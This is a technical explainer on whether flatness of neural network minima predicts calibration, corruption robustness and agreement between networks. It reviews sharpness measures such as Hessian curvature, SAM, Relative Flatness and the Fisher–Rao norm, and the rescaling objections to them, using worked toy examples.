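# Do flat minima predict calibration and robustness to image corruptions in trained classifiers?

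## What flatness is supposed to predict, and how each outcome is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple calculations using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes few mistakes on a set of labelled example images. Many different settings of the weights achieve this about equally well, and since the 1990s researchers have looked for a way to tell, from the training data alone, which settings also do well on new images. Flatness is one of the best-known candidates. A setting is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the training error, and sharp if small changes greatly increase it.

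Researchers originally hoped that flatness would predict test accuracy, the share of new images that a network classifies correctly. They later hoped that flat networks would also have confidence that matches their accuracy, stay accurate on blurred or noisy images, and make predictions that agree with those of other networks trained in the same way. Each of these outcomes needs its own measurement, and success on one guarantees little about the others.

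### From weights to loss

For each image, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is 1 if the image shows a cat and −1 if it shows a dog.

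Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class. Here it is 0.41 if the true class is cat, 1.41 if it is dog and 2.41 if it is truck. The training loss is the average of this loss over all training images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, takes a small random batch of images and computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the batch's loss increases fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction and repeats the process many thousands of times.

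A minimum is a point in weight space from which no small move lowers the loss. Trained classifiers usually reach one only approximately. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up all its logits always lowers the loss further. For example, doubling the cat picture's three logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged, but raises the confidence to 0.87 and lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. Unless training penalises large weights, the loss therefore has no minimum to reach, and training stops while the loss can still fall.

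### Flat and sharp in one dimension

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and its training loss has two minima. Near $w = 1$ the loss is $0.02 + 50(w-1)^2$, and near $w = 4$ it is $0.02 + 0.5(w-4)^2$. The loss is 0.02 at both minima, but moving the weight by 0.1 raises it to 0.52 near the first and to 0.025 near the second. The first minimum is called sharp and the second flat. Their curvatures, measured by the second derivative, are 100 and 1.

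If the loss on new images follows the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, a network at the bottom of the sharp valley has a test loss of 0.52 and one at the bottom of the flat valley has 0.025, even though their training losses are equal. This picture, which has done much to make flatness seem obviously good, assumes that training and test loss differ by a shift in weight space. If the two curves differ in height or shape, flatness offers no such protection.

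The weights of a real network can move in millions of directions, and a minimum can be steep in a few of them and flat in the rest. Summarizing this as one number requires choosing a measure of flatness, and different measures do not always agree.

### Where the idea came from

In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* proposed searching for large connected regions of weight space in which the error stays about the same. The argument came from information theory. A sender can transmit a trained weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, writing one bit each time to identify the half that contains the weight, until the remaining interval lies within the network's tolerance. For a weight between −8 and 8, four bits always suffice if the network tolerates an error of 1 in either direction, but the sender may need eleven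 if it tolerates only 0.01. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe, and according to the minimum description length principle, models with short descriptions generalise better because they have less capacity to store accidental features of the training data.

In their longer paper, *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) required all weight settings in a flat region to produce almost identical outputs, as well as nearly constant error. Most later work dropped the condition on outputs and kept only the loss. They tested flat minimum search, an algorithm that penalised the precision of the weights, on a noisy two-class task with 200 training points. The lowest possible error on this task was 9.27%. Ten ordinarily trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while their ten counterparts trained with flat minimum search ended at most 0.25 points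 above it.

A remark about another experiment, on predicting the German stock index, reports that flat minimum search typically got more predictions right than weight decay (a penalty on large weights), yet often had a higher squared error. It tended to choose large weights and strong outputs, so its few mistakes were large. This resembles a familiar calibration problem, in which a model is right more often but too confident when it is wrong. The remark proves little, though, because nobody measured calibration and the training set had only 24 examples.

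Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues popularized the idea in deep learning with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, five times each, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was nearly the same in most cases, but test accuracy differed. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a deep convolutional network reached 63.1% test accuracy with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. The researchers then searched a tiny box around each solution for the highest loss. Their score for the relative rise in loss was 13 for the small-batch solution and 422 for the large-batch one. They suggested that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this.

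Large batches raised sharpness and lowered test accuracy on all six networks, but the sizes of the two changes did not correspond. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. In the CIFAR-100 example, sharpness rose 33-fold and accuracy fell by more than 5 points. Batch size also affects more than sharpness, since a larger batch means fewer weight updates for the same number of passes through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) examined the same accuracy gap, and a later survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes work that traced the gap to the small number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number. The field's best-known evidence for flat minima therefore already had a confound similar to those in the newer claims.

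In recent theory, even the link between flatness and generalisation holds only under certain conditions. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) studies networks with one input and one hidden layer, under the two-class form of cross-entropy. It shows that arbitrarily flat solutions can fit every training point yet need not generalise, and it guarantees generalisation only when flatness is combined with low confidence. In a more general setting, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, derive a flatness measure that tracks the gap between training and test performance if the network is calibrated and certain quantities are uncorrelated. The measure remains a reliable estimate for uncalibrated networks if they are not overly confident. People had hoped that flatness would lead to well-calibrated confidence, but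 in these results reasonable confidence is part of what makes flatness informative about generalisation.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

If flat minima are good, one can try to train for them directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the method that most of the later experiments use, SAM for short. Instead of the loss at the current weights $\theta$, SAM minimises the highest loss within a radius $\rho$ of them:

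$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

Finding the true maximum at every update would cost too much, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill. Each update has two parts, both computed on the same batch:

$$\tilde{\theta}_t = \theta_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|_2}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde{\theta}_t).$$

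Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction of steepest ascent of the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights with learning rate $\eta$. Foret and colleagues found 0.05 to be a good default for $\rho$.

The two valleys from before show the intended effect of SAM. Suppose the weight starts 0.001 to the right of each minimum, with $\rho = 0.05$ and a learning rate of 0.01. In the sharp valley, the gradient at the uphill point is 5.1, and the update moves the weight about 0.05, across the valley floor, so the weight cannot come to rest there. In the flat valley, the gradient is 0.051 and the weight moves by only 0.0005.

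SAM needs two gradient computations per update, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and used the better result from ordinary training. A WideResNet, a common convolutional network, had an error rate of 16.5% on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs of SAM with basic data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), compared with 18.8% for ordinary training. The theoretical motivation for SAM was a bound on the expected loss on new data from the same source as the training data. The bound depends on the highest training loss at nearby weights and the size of the weights. It does not address blurred images or whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

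### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence means what it appears to mean: among predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual score is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

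Take 1,000 test images and three bins:

| Confidence range | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.10, or 10%. The network is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but these errors don't cancel because the ECE uses absolute values. A network with a low ECE can still be poor. If it is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 for every image, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

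Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew wide attention to calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which showed that the deep networks of the day were overconfident. Measured with 15 bins, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, while LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, had 4.9%. They argue that after a network has learned to classify nearly all its training images, it can still lower the loss by growing more confident, following the downward slope described above, but that this extra confidence isn't justified on new images.

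Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error by dividing all logits by one number $T$, fitted on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.3% for the ResNet and 2.0% for LeNet, although the ResNet's error had been more than three times LeNet's before scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that overall confidence is a main confounder when comparing the calibration of different models, and that temperature scaling removes it. Anyone who claims that flat networks are better calibrated should therefore state whether this holds before scaling, after it, or both.

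Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give a reason to expect flatness to improve calibration. They argue that miscalibration worsens as a network overfits and SAM reduces overfitting, so SAM should reduce miscalibration. Earlier studies had observed lower calibration error under SAM. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) groups those observations with others in which controlling the growth or fragility of margins improved calibration, which suggests that margins and flatness may affect calibration partly through the same mechanism.

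### Corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created the standard test for ordinary image damage, as opposed to adversarial changes that an attacker computes to cause a mistake. ImageNet-C applies the damage to ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C do the same for smaller images in 10, 100 and 200 classes. As *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) lists them for TinyImageNet-C, there are 15 types in four groups:

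- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Corruption accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies on these 75 versions. Some papers instead report mean corruption error, where lower is better.

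*Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) repeats Hendrycks and Dietterich's suggestion that such a varied set can serve as a general indicator of robustness. Average accuracy can still rise when a network gets worse on most of the corruptions. If a network gains 15 points on each of the three noise types and loses 3 points on each of the other twelve, its average rises by 0.6 points. Accuracy on clean images also affects the score. If one network falls from 95% on clean images to 75% on corrupted ones, and another falls from 90% to 72%, the first has the higher corruption accuracy but also the larger drop.

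Flatness is expected to predict robustness by analogy, because a network that tolerates small changes to its weights may also tolerate changes to its input. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) similarly argues that flat minima help explain why training on altered images makes networks more robust.

### Agreement between networks

Train the same design twice with different random seeds, and the two networks will classify some images differently. Prediction disagreement is the share of test images on which they do:

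$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_n;\theta_1) \neq f(x_n;\theta_2)\bigr],$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the class that the network with weights $\theta$ predicts for image $x$. Accuracy limits this number without fixing it. Two networks that are each 90% accurate disagree on none of the images if they make identical mistakes, and on 20% if they never err on the same one. At 99% accuracy the ceiling is 2%.

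*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) treats low disagreement between networks as a sign of reliability, since users would not want a diagnosis to depend on a random seed. Low disagreement is not always desirable, though, because ensembles, which average several networks, often benefit from the differences between them. There is also less reason to expect flatness to predict low disagreement than to predict the other outcomes. Under the 1997 definition, outputs are nearly identical across one flat region, but two networks that start from different random weights may well end up in different regions.

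### Three questions under one claim

"Flat minima are more reliable" can mean at least three things:

1. Across a collection of trained networks, do the flatter ones score better?
2. Does sharpness still predict the score once the network's accuracy is known?
3. Does lowering the sharpness of a network improve its score?

A correlation shows only whether flatness and an outcome vary together across a collection of models, and the result depends on which models the collection contains. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that a trend within each architecture can reverse when results from several architectures are plotted together, an instance of Simpson's paradox.

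Even if sharpness correlates strongly with calibration error (ECE), it may not help predict ECE once accuracy is known. Suppose that in some collection of networks ECE is always 0.6 times the error rate, and that the flatter networks are also more accurate. The flattest, at 90% accuracy, has an ECE of 6%, and the sharpest, at 80%, has an ECE of 12%. Sharpness and ECE then correlate strongly, but accuracy alone already determines ECE. Such a constant ratio is plausible. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of only 0.4% on a dataset of house numbers where the network had a 2% error rate, and noted that the ratio of ECE to error was in line with other datasets.

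Testing whether lowering sharpness helps requires an intervention, usually training with SAM. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) compares networks trained with SAM and with SGD on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. It finds the SAM networks consistently more accurate, with a best ResNet-18 result of 76.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and treats this as confirmation that models at flatter minima are more robust. But the comparison supports only the claim that SAM training helped, because SAM changes more than flatness. It raises clean accuracy in many settings, and Tan and colleagues argue that it also limits confidence by implicitly penalizing overly certain predictions. SAM also doesn't always lower sharpness. In many of the image experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, networks trained with SAM were sharper than the plain baseline but better calibrated and more robust.

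## How sharpness is measured, and what the measures respond to

Some sharpness measures change when one alters the weights without changing any prediction. Others depend mostly on how confidently the network fits the images used to measure sharpness.

### Curvature at the minimum

At a minimum $\theta$, a small change $\delta$ to the weights raises the loss by approximately

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta,$$

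where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum of all the curvatures.

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian $H$ has more than 100 trillion entries, and researchers don't compute it in full. They can instead multiply $H$ by a vector, which takes about as much computation as two gradients. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature and yields the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. Averaging $v^{\top}Hv$ over random vectors $v$ with entries of 1 and −1 estimates the trace.

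For cross-entropy loss, the Hessian splits into two parts:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}J_i^{\top}P(p_i)\,J_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})\,\nabla^2 z_{ik},\qquad P(p)=\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

Here $J_i$ holds the first derivatives of image $i$'s logits $z_{ik}$, $p_i$ holds its predicted probabilities, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Gauss–Newton sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the part of the Hessian that contains $J_i$. The other part contains the errors $p_{ik}-y_{ik}$, so it shrinks as the network fits its training images. The matrix $P(p)$ shrinks as confidence grows, so curvature depends on confidence, which also affects calibration.

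Shoham and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which the largest eigenvalue was sometimes negatively correlated with the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance), meaning that sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

### Loss rise within a radius

Instead of computing derivatives, one can move the weights and see how much the loss rises. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, write the worst-case version that Keskar and colleagues used, slightly simplified, as

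$$\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\,L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)}{1+L(\theta)}\;\approx\;\frac{\lambda_{\max}\,\epsilon^2}{2\,(1+L(\theta))}.$$

Worst-case sharpness is the largest increase in loss within a given radius of the trained weights. At a minimum, for a small fixed radius, it is approximately proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. Finding this largest increase takes many gradient computations, so sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) approximates it with a single gradient ascent step.

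The average-case version tries many nearby weight settings and needs no gradients. Mason-Williams and colleagues use 100 of them:

$$S(\theta)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L(\theta+\delta_n)-L(\theta)}{\rho}\right|,\qquad \|\delta_n\|_2=0.005\,\rho.$$

With SAM's usual radius $\rho=0.05$, each setting lies only 0.00025 from the trained weights. Sharpness averaged over random directions depends on the trace of the Hessian $H$, because the mean rise in loss at distance $r$ in a network with $n$ weights is about $r^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)/(2n)$.

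Worst-case and average-case sharpness can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose network A has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 999, while network B has a curvature of 1 in all 1,000 directions. At a distance of 0.1 from the minimum, the worst-case rise in loss is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, so A is a hundred times sharper by this measure. The average rise is 0.00055 for A and 0.005 for B, which makes A about nine times flatter.

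Because the average-case formula takes an absolute value, rises and falls in loss do not cancel, so if training stopped on a slight slope, the slope counts as sharpness. The slope's contribution is proportional to the distance and the curvature's to the distance squared, so at a distance of 0.00025 even a gentle slope can outweigh the curvature.

### The rescaling objection

All these measures can give different values for the same function, depending on which weights the network uses to compute it. Dinh and colleagues showed this with ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a unit's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged.

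Take the smallest possible case, with one weight per layer:

$$f(x)=w_2\,\max(0,\,w_1x).$$

An input of 3 gives $1\times 1\times 3=3$ with weights $(1, 1)$ and $0.1\times 10\times 3=3$ with weights $(10, 0.1)$. The two sets of weights give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

Now let the training set contain one example, $x=1$ with target 1, and use the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-1)^2$ to keep the arithmetic simple. Both versions fit the example exactly. Their Hessians are

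$$H_{(1,\,1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_{(10,\,0.1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&1\\1&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rescaling divides the curvature for the enlarged weight by 100 and multiplies the curvature for the reduced weight by 100. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises from 2 to 100.01. In the original network, raising $w_2$ by 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 1.1, which gives a loss of 0.005. In the rescaled network, the same increase changes the output from 1 to 2, which gives a loss of 0.5.

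Using 1,000 instead of 10 would make the minimum sharper still. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. Looking at many eigenvalues doesn't avoid the problem, because in deeper networks rescaling can make all but at most n of the nonzero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

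Worst-case sharpness fails because the first layer can be shrunk until its length equals the search radius. A move within that radius can then set the whole layer to zero, which leaves a network that gives every input the same output. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness, a large connected region with nearly constant error, fails because it makes all minima equally flat. In the toy network, the loss is zero along the whole infinite curve $w_1w_2=1$, and the region of low loss around it has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum with nonzero layers lies in a similarly infinite region.

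Batch normalisation standardises a layer's outputs before passing them on, so doubling the weights just before this step leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature for those weights by four. Two networks can therefore differ in measured curvature only because one was trained with a stronger penalty on large weights.

The objection shows that artificially sharp versions of a minimum can exist, but not that training ends at them. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well had tended to be flatter. Shoham and colleagues add that weight decay breaks the symmetry. In the toy network, the sum of squared weights is 2 for $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 for $(10, 0.1)$, so a penalty on that sum strongly favours the first.

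Their own flatness measure is the soft rank of the Hessian,

$$\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(H(H+cI)^{-1}\bigr)=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+c},$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues and $c$ is the weight decay coefficient. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is far above $c$ and as nearly 0 if it is far below. With $c=0.01$, the toy network scores 0.995 before rescaling and 0.9999 after it. As $c$ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, the number of directions with any curvature, which rescaling cannot change.

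### Measures that survive rescaling

The common remedy is to judge a weight change by its size relative to the weight. Adaptive sharpness applies this to the worst-case search. It divides each weight's change by the size of that weight before applying the limit on distance:

$$\max_{\|\delta/|\theta|\|_2\le\rho}\,L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta).$$

If each weight may move in proportion to its size, a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. This exactly offsets the rescaling, because the larger weight needs the larger move to have the same effect. The search takes the same compute as an ordinary worst-case search.

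One can also multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, developed a fuller version for a single layer. If $w_s$ is the row of weights leading to unit $s$ of that layer and $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of the Hessian for rows $s$ and $s'$, Relative Flatness is

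$$\kappa(w)=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

A higher value means a sharper minimum, despite the name. The measure comes from a link between weights and features, the numbers $\phi(x)$ that a layer receives for an image $x$. The layer computes $w\phi(x)$, and for any matrix $A$

$$(w+wA)\,\phi(x)=w\,\bigl(\phi(x)+A\phi(x)\bigr).$$

Changing the weights in proportion to themselves has exactly the same effect as changing every image's features in proportion to themselves. Petzka and colleagues use this to show that, at a minimum, changing each image's $m$ features in random directions by a small fraction $\delta$ of their length raises the average loss by about $\delta^2\kappa/2m$.

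Their proof assumes that the correct label stays the same when the features change slightly. They tested how much this assumption matters on artificial two-class data, drawing 100 datasets of 500 points at each of several distances between the classes. Relative Flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap when the classes were further apart, and the correlation disappeared when they were so close that labels changed within small neighbourhoods.

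Petzka and colleagues compared 110 minima of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 images. Of the five measures they tested, Relative Flatness had the highest correlation with the generalisation gap, ahead of the Hessian trace, and the Fisher–Rao norm had the lowest. Only Relative Flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm are unaffected by rescaling, so that property is evidently not enough to make a measure predictive.

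Here are the values for the toy network:

| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss rise within 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive sharpness, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative Flatness, either layer | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0 | 0 |

Relative Flatness is also sensitive to one kind of rescaling. Multiplying a single unit's incoming weights by some number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the measure only if the unit feeds the layer under study. To cover that case, Petzka and colleagues first rescale each of the layer's features using its variance over the sample.

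Relative Flatness multiplies curvature by weight size, so it can change even when curvature doesn't. In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian doesn't depend on the weights, and the measure reduces to a constant times the sum of squared weights, which is the ridge penalty. A "sharper" solution in this setting is one with larger weights.

### Fisher–Rao: a slope that stands in for curvature

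The Fisher–Rao norm is zero in the table because the toy network fits its only example perfectly. The same happens in large classifiers. The norm is

$$\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{FR}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle\theta,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\rangle^2},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. Each inner product is the rate at which that loss changes if all the weights grow in the same proportion. Rescaling two layers leaves it alone, since the gradient for a weight shrinks by the factor by which the weight grows. But it contains only first derivatives. It is a slope in one direction, while curvature depends on second derivatives.

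Using the slope to measure sharpness relies on a link between gradients and the Hessian. Shoham and colleagues prove that the average of $\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^{\top}$ equals the Hessian if the network is calibrated and its errors and uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. An overfitted network is not calibrated, so its slope can be a poor substitute for curvature.

What the norm measures becomes clearer in a ReLU network with $D$ layers of weights and no additive constants. Multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies every logit by $c^D$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $\langle\theta,\nabla z_k\rangle=D\,z_k$ for each logit. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k-y_k$, so by the chain rule

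$$\langle\theta,\nabla\ell\rangle=D\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,z_k=-D\sum_{k\neq t}p_k\,(z_t-z_k),$$

where $t$ is the true class. With two classes and margin $m$, this has size $Dm/(1+e^{m})$. Leaving out the factor $D$, the value is 0.24 at a margin of 2, 0.033 at 5, 0.00045 at 10 and 0.0000046 at 15. The margin grows, but the probability of the wrong class shrinks exponentially, and the product goes to zero. With more classes, the same happens to every term of the sum.

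Doubling the last layer's weights raises an image's margin from 5 to 10. The predicted class stays the same, but the image's contribution to the Fisher–Rao norm falls by a factor of about 74. Unlike the rescaling trick, this changes the network's probabilities. A very low Fisher–Rao norm may therefore mean only that the network assigns nearly all its probability to one class for every training image, as overconfident classifiers typically do.

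The norm takes little compute, but its factor for the number of layers complicates comparisons between designs. Mason-Williams and colleagues count 21 weight layers for ResNet-18, 18 for VGG19 (an older convolutional network) and 26 for their vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With identical logits and labels, the layer count alone would make the transformer's norm 44% higher than VGG19's. Their printed formula also omits the square on the inner product. This is probably a misprint, because without the square the number under the root would usually be negative for a well-fitted network.

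### Adding the same vector to every class

Layer rescaling is only one way to change a classifier's weights without changing its predicted probabilities. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and each class's logit is the inner product of its row with the image's features $h$. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row adds $v^{\top}h$ to every logit. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same.

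Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined what this does to Relative Flatness in the last layer. If $W$ is the matrix of class rows, then for one image

$$\kappa=\|h\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(W^{\top}P(p)W\bigr)\;\le\;\|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|^2\,\bigl(1-\|p\|^2\bigr),$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Some recent work uses the upper bound on the right as a convenient proxy. The exact measure depends only on differences between rows. With two classes it is $\|h\|^2\,p(1-p)\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, and adding $v$ to both rows leaves it alone. The proxy contains the total size of the weights, which $v$ can increase without limit.

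For a classifier with two classes, one feature equal to 1, and weight rows of 1 and −1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the exact measure and the proxy are both 0.42. Adding 10 to each row gives 11 and 9, which leaves the probabilities and the exact measure unchanged but raises the proxy to 42.4.

Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the proxy fixes this problem. In the example, the average is 10, and subtracting it restores 1 and −1. Opazo proves that this row-centering gives the smallest value the proxy can take among all equivalent versions, and that this value is still an upper bound on the exact measure.

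The problem also appears without an extreme vector. A common convention in statistics subtracts one class's row from every row, which sets that class's row to zero. Averaged over the choice of class, this makes the proxy exactly twice the centered version. The effect was modest in ordinary training. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the raw proxy started about 10 to 12% above the centered one, and weight decay made the two converge.

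The defect matters more if one trains against the proxy. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with identical predictions, shifted the rows of one model in each pair so that its proxy was 100 times larger, and gave both models a single training update that included the proxy. After the update, the two models made different predictions in all 45 pairs. With the centered proxy, their predictions stayed the same to within numerical precision. The hundredfold shift was deliberately extreme. Centering also doesn't make the bound tight. In small transformers trained on modular addition, the centered proxy was still more than 100 times the exact value.

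This shift doesn't affect the plain curvature measures. It moves the loss surface sideways without changing its shape, so the Hessian and the loss rise within a fixed radius stay the same. It can change adaptive sharpness, because larger weights give that measure a larger region to search. Multiplying by weight size therefore removes the sensitivity to rescaling but can introduce sensitivity to this shift. The Fisher–Rao norm is unaffected by rescaling, and also by this shift because the errors $p_k-y_k$ add up to zero across classes. Mason-Williams and colleagues use the exact form of Relative Flatness, so Opazo's criticism of the proxy doesn't apply to their values.

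Opazo also found a more basic problem, that a published robustness guarantee built on the proxy left out first-order terms. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of individual images average to zero, but each one need not be zero. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, Opazo moved the last-layer features of 2,048 test images by 0.1% of their length in the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The median first-order term was 10.6 times as large as the curvature term from the proxy. Even a sound curvature measure may therefore miss most of the effect of a small feature change on a single image's loss.

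### Which data and which layer

Any of these numbers also depends on the images used to compute it. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after randomising between none and all of the labels. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the labels it was given. They then measured all of them on the original images with the correct labels:

| Labels randomised | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
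|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.031 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 108 | 38.6 |
| 60% | 204 | 45.0 |
| 100% | 283 | 47.1 |

They interpret the rise in both columns as a sign that more complex functions have sharper minima. For the Fisher–Rao norm, the formula above gives a simpler explanation. A network that has learned a wrong label for an image is confidently wrong when evaluated against the correct label, and the inner product is then about $D$ times the gap between the two logits. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten classes, the results at the four nonzero settings (20, 40, 60 and 80%) and at full randomisation all imply a typical gap of 12 to 14. The gap hardly changes between networks, so most of the growth in the norm comes from the increasing share of wrong answers. Because these gaps are plausible, they also suggest that the software does square the inner product.

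Relative Flatness rose by only 40%. The last layer's second derivatives depend only on the features and predicted probabilities, not on the label.

Measured sharpness can also depend on whether clean or augmented images are used. For ResNet-18 networks trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10, the average-case loss rise was 0.19 on augmented training images and 0.016 on clean ones. Adding SAM to augmentation appeared to lower sharpness on augmented images to 0.13 but raise it on clean ones to 0.020. VGG19 showed the same reversal. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that the choice of data does not change the trends. This is true of the comparison with their unregularised baseline, which was far flatter on both kinds of data, but not of the effect of adding SAM. In ResNet-18, Fisher–Rao and Relative Flatness differed by less than 10% between clean and augmented images.

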